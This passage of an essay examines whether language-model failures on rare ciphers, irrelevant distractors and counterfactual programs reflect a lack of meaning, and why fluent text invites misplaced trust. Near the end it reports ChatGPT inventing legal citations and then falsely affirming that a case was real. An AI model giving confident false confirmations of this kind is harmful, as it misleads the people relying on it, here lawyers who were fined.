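This is one of the best predictions about language models made from their training. It supports the view that training a model to predict text still affects its behaviour when people use it for something else. It doesn't support the idea that the model fails because it lacks meaning. The man in Searle's Chinese room could decode shift-cipher messages perfectly, whatever the shift, and add in base 9, without understanding a word. Both tasks require only following rules about the shapes of symbols, so a system's failure at them can't be due to a lack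 of anything beyond shapes. McCoy and colleagues list difficulty with tasks that depend on meaning, and the lack of a body, as separate weaknesses.

Reasoning models are still sensitive to likelihood, but less so. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems in writing before answering. It did almost equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks. For instance, it scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

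The model also tended to write more hidden reasoning when the answer was unlikely, so McCoy and colleagues could detect a difference in difficulty even where accuracy was close to perfect. A later model that gets every cipher right might still write more reasoning for unlikely answers, but this sensitivity would not limit which ciphers it can solve.

### Five small kiwis

The most widely discussed test of brittleness is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Apple. It turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics, into templates whose names and numbers could be changed. It also added irrelevant remarks to some problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted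 the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues took the results as support for their hypothesis that language models imitate the reasoning steps in their training data instead of reasoning logically. The results for new names and numbers are weak evidence for this. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, and critics argued that the drops are not statistically significant under a more suitable test. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from the critics' assumptions, but they don't adopt those assumptions.

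The irrelevant remarks had a much larger effect. Accuracy generally didn't recover even when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem without the remark. Of all these tests, this one best supports an explanation in terms of meaning, because anyone who knows what a kiwi is knows that a small one still counts toward the total. Mirzadeh and colleagues say the models turn statements into arithmetic without understanding them.

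But o1-mini could surely have explained that small kiwis are kiwis. School problems rarely include numbers that the solution doesn't need, so a solver who has seen thousands of them learns to use every number. People expect the same in conversation, since a speaker who mentions five small kiwis normally has a reason. Some schoolchildren would probably subtract the small kiwis too. The paper claims that a child who really understood the mathematics wouldn't be confused by a change of names, but it gives no results from children.

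o1-preview made a less excusable mistake on a shopping problem that listed current prices and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower the year before. When asked what the customer should pay now, it calculated the bill at last year's prices.

### Distractors in 2026

Models that reason before answering have since become much harder to distract, at least on formal problems. *QMFOL* (2026) tested models on logic problems with up to 20 irrelevant rules mixed in with the ones they needed:

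| Model | No irrelevant rules | 20 irrelevant rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 68.06% | 54.69% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 98.09% | 96.35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.65% | 98.78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.94% | 76.56% |

The two GPT-5.4 rows are the most informative. The model lost over 13 points with reasoning off, but less than 2 with high reasoning. High reasoning gave it more room to work out which rules mattered, but no body or new contact with the world. The difference fits a failure to use available information much better than a lack of meaning.

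Training a model to reason isn't always enough to make it ignore irrelevant information, or even necessary. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested models on short chains of deduction with irrelevant rules added. Several open models still scored 100% with 128 irrelevant rules, including Gemma 3 27B, which has no special training in reasoning. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which has that training, fell to 65% with 64 irrelevant rules.

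Irrelevant material also does more harm when it resembles the question. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that reasoning models wrote more and became less accurate as this similarity increased. The length of the material didn't explain the extra writing, so the models were probably treating similar material as useful. An unrelated logical rule may therefore be easier to ignore than an irrelevant detail about five kiwis in a problem about kiwis.

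*DAGGER* (2026), which added irrelevant details to mathematics problems in Bengali, supports this. Details about related people or things lowered performance most. Ordinary models lost up to 40.7 points, and even models specialised for reasoning lost between 14.2 and 19.9, although the best of these had only 8 billion parameters.

*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) found another weakness with a harder test. Models had to work out what a program would have produced from a different input when part of the program's state was hidden. Suppose a program adds a secret number to its input, and an input of 3 gives 8. To work out what an input of 4 would have given, a solver must first infer that the secret number is 5, then add it to 4 to get 9. The paper's problems were much harder. The reasoning models o4-mini and QwQ-32B were almost perfect when they only had to run a program with a changed input,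 but got fewer than half right when they also had to infer something hidden. Both models are from 2025, so this weakness may already have shrunk too.

The failures from 2023 and 2024 were therefore mostly temporary, but the broader warning about brittleness still holds in a weaker form. Models still do better on familiar versions of a task, as the taxi networks did on trips without detours. How much better depends on the model's size, its training and how long it reasons. Anyone who attributes brittleness to missing meaning would have to explain why more reasoning time removes so much of it.

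### Trust in fluent text

ELIZA, the 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist, had no learned knowledge. Joseph Weizenbaum recalled in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after typing a few messages to it. Bender and Koller cite people's attachment to ELIZA as evidence that humans are quick to attribute meaning and even intelligence to a machine, including when they know it is a machine.

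Surveys have found similar attributions to modern chatbots. For *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models* (2024), Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 people in the United States how far ChatGPT was capable of having experiences. About two thirds attributed at least some possibility of experience to it, which is less dramatic than it sounds because it includes anyone who didn't completely rule it out. People who used ChatGPT more tended to attribute more experience to it, but the survey can't show whether using it changed their minds or whether people already inclined to see a mind in it used it more.

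In another survey, reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues, 2025), one in five American adults in 2023 believed that some AI system was already sentient. People could believe that a system has experiences without believing that it understands language, or the reverse.

The beliefs reported in these surveys may be true, but they are poor evidence about the systems. People saw a mind in ELIZA, a program that rearranged their own sentences, so they would probably see one in ChatGPT whether or not it had one. Because the impression is almost as likely in either case, by Bayes' rule it should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether ChatGPT has a mind. The same reasoning applies to someone who chats with a model for ten minutes and feels that it has no mind.

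The warning about misplaced trust doesn't depend on what models can do, because it concerns an inference people make from fluent text. That inference would be unreliable even if every current model understood every word. Better models may increase the risk. Suppose a user checks every answer from a model that is wrong 20% of the time and catches all its mistakes. If a new model is wrong only 2% of the time and the user stops checking, two mistakes in every hundred answers get through, up from none.

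In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered that it was. Asking for confirmation makes sense with an honest colleague, but a chatbot may produce the confirmation in the same way it produced the citation.

People can test whether to trust a model's answers by looking up the legal cases it cites. A lawyer who checked a thousand citations and found no mistakes would have good grounds for relying on the next one.
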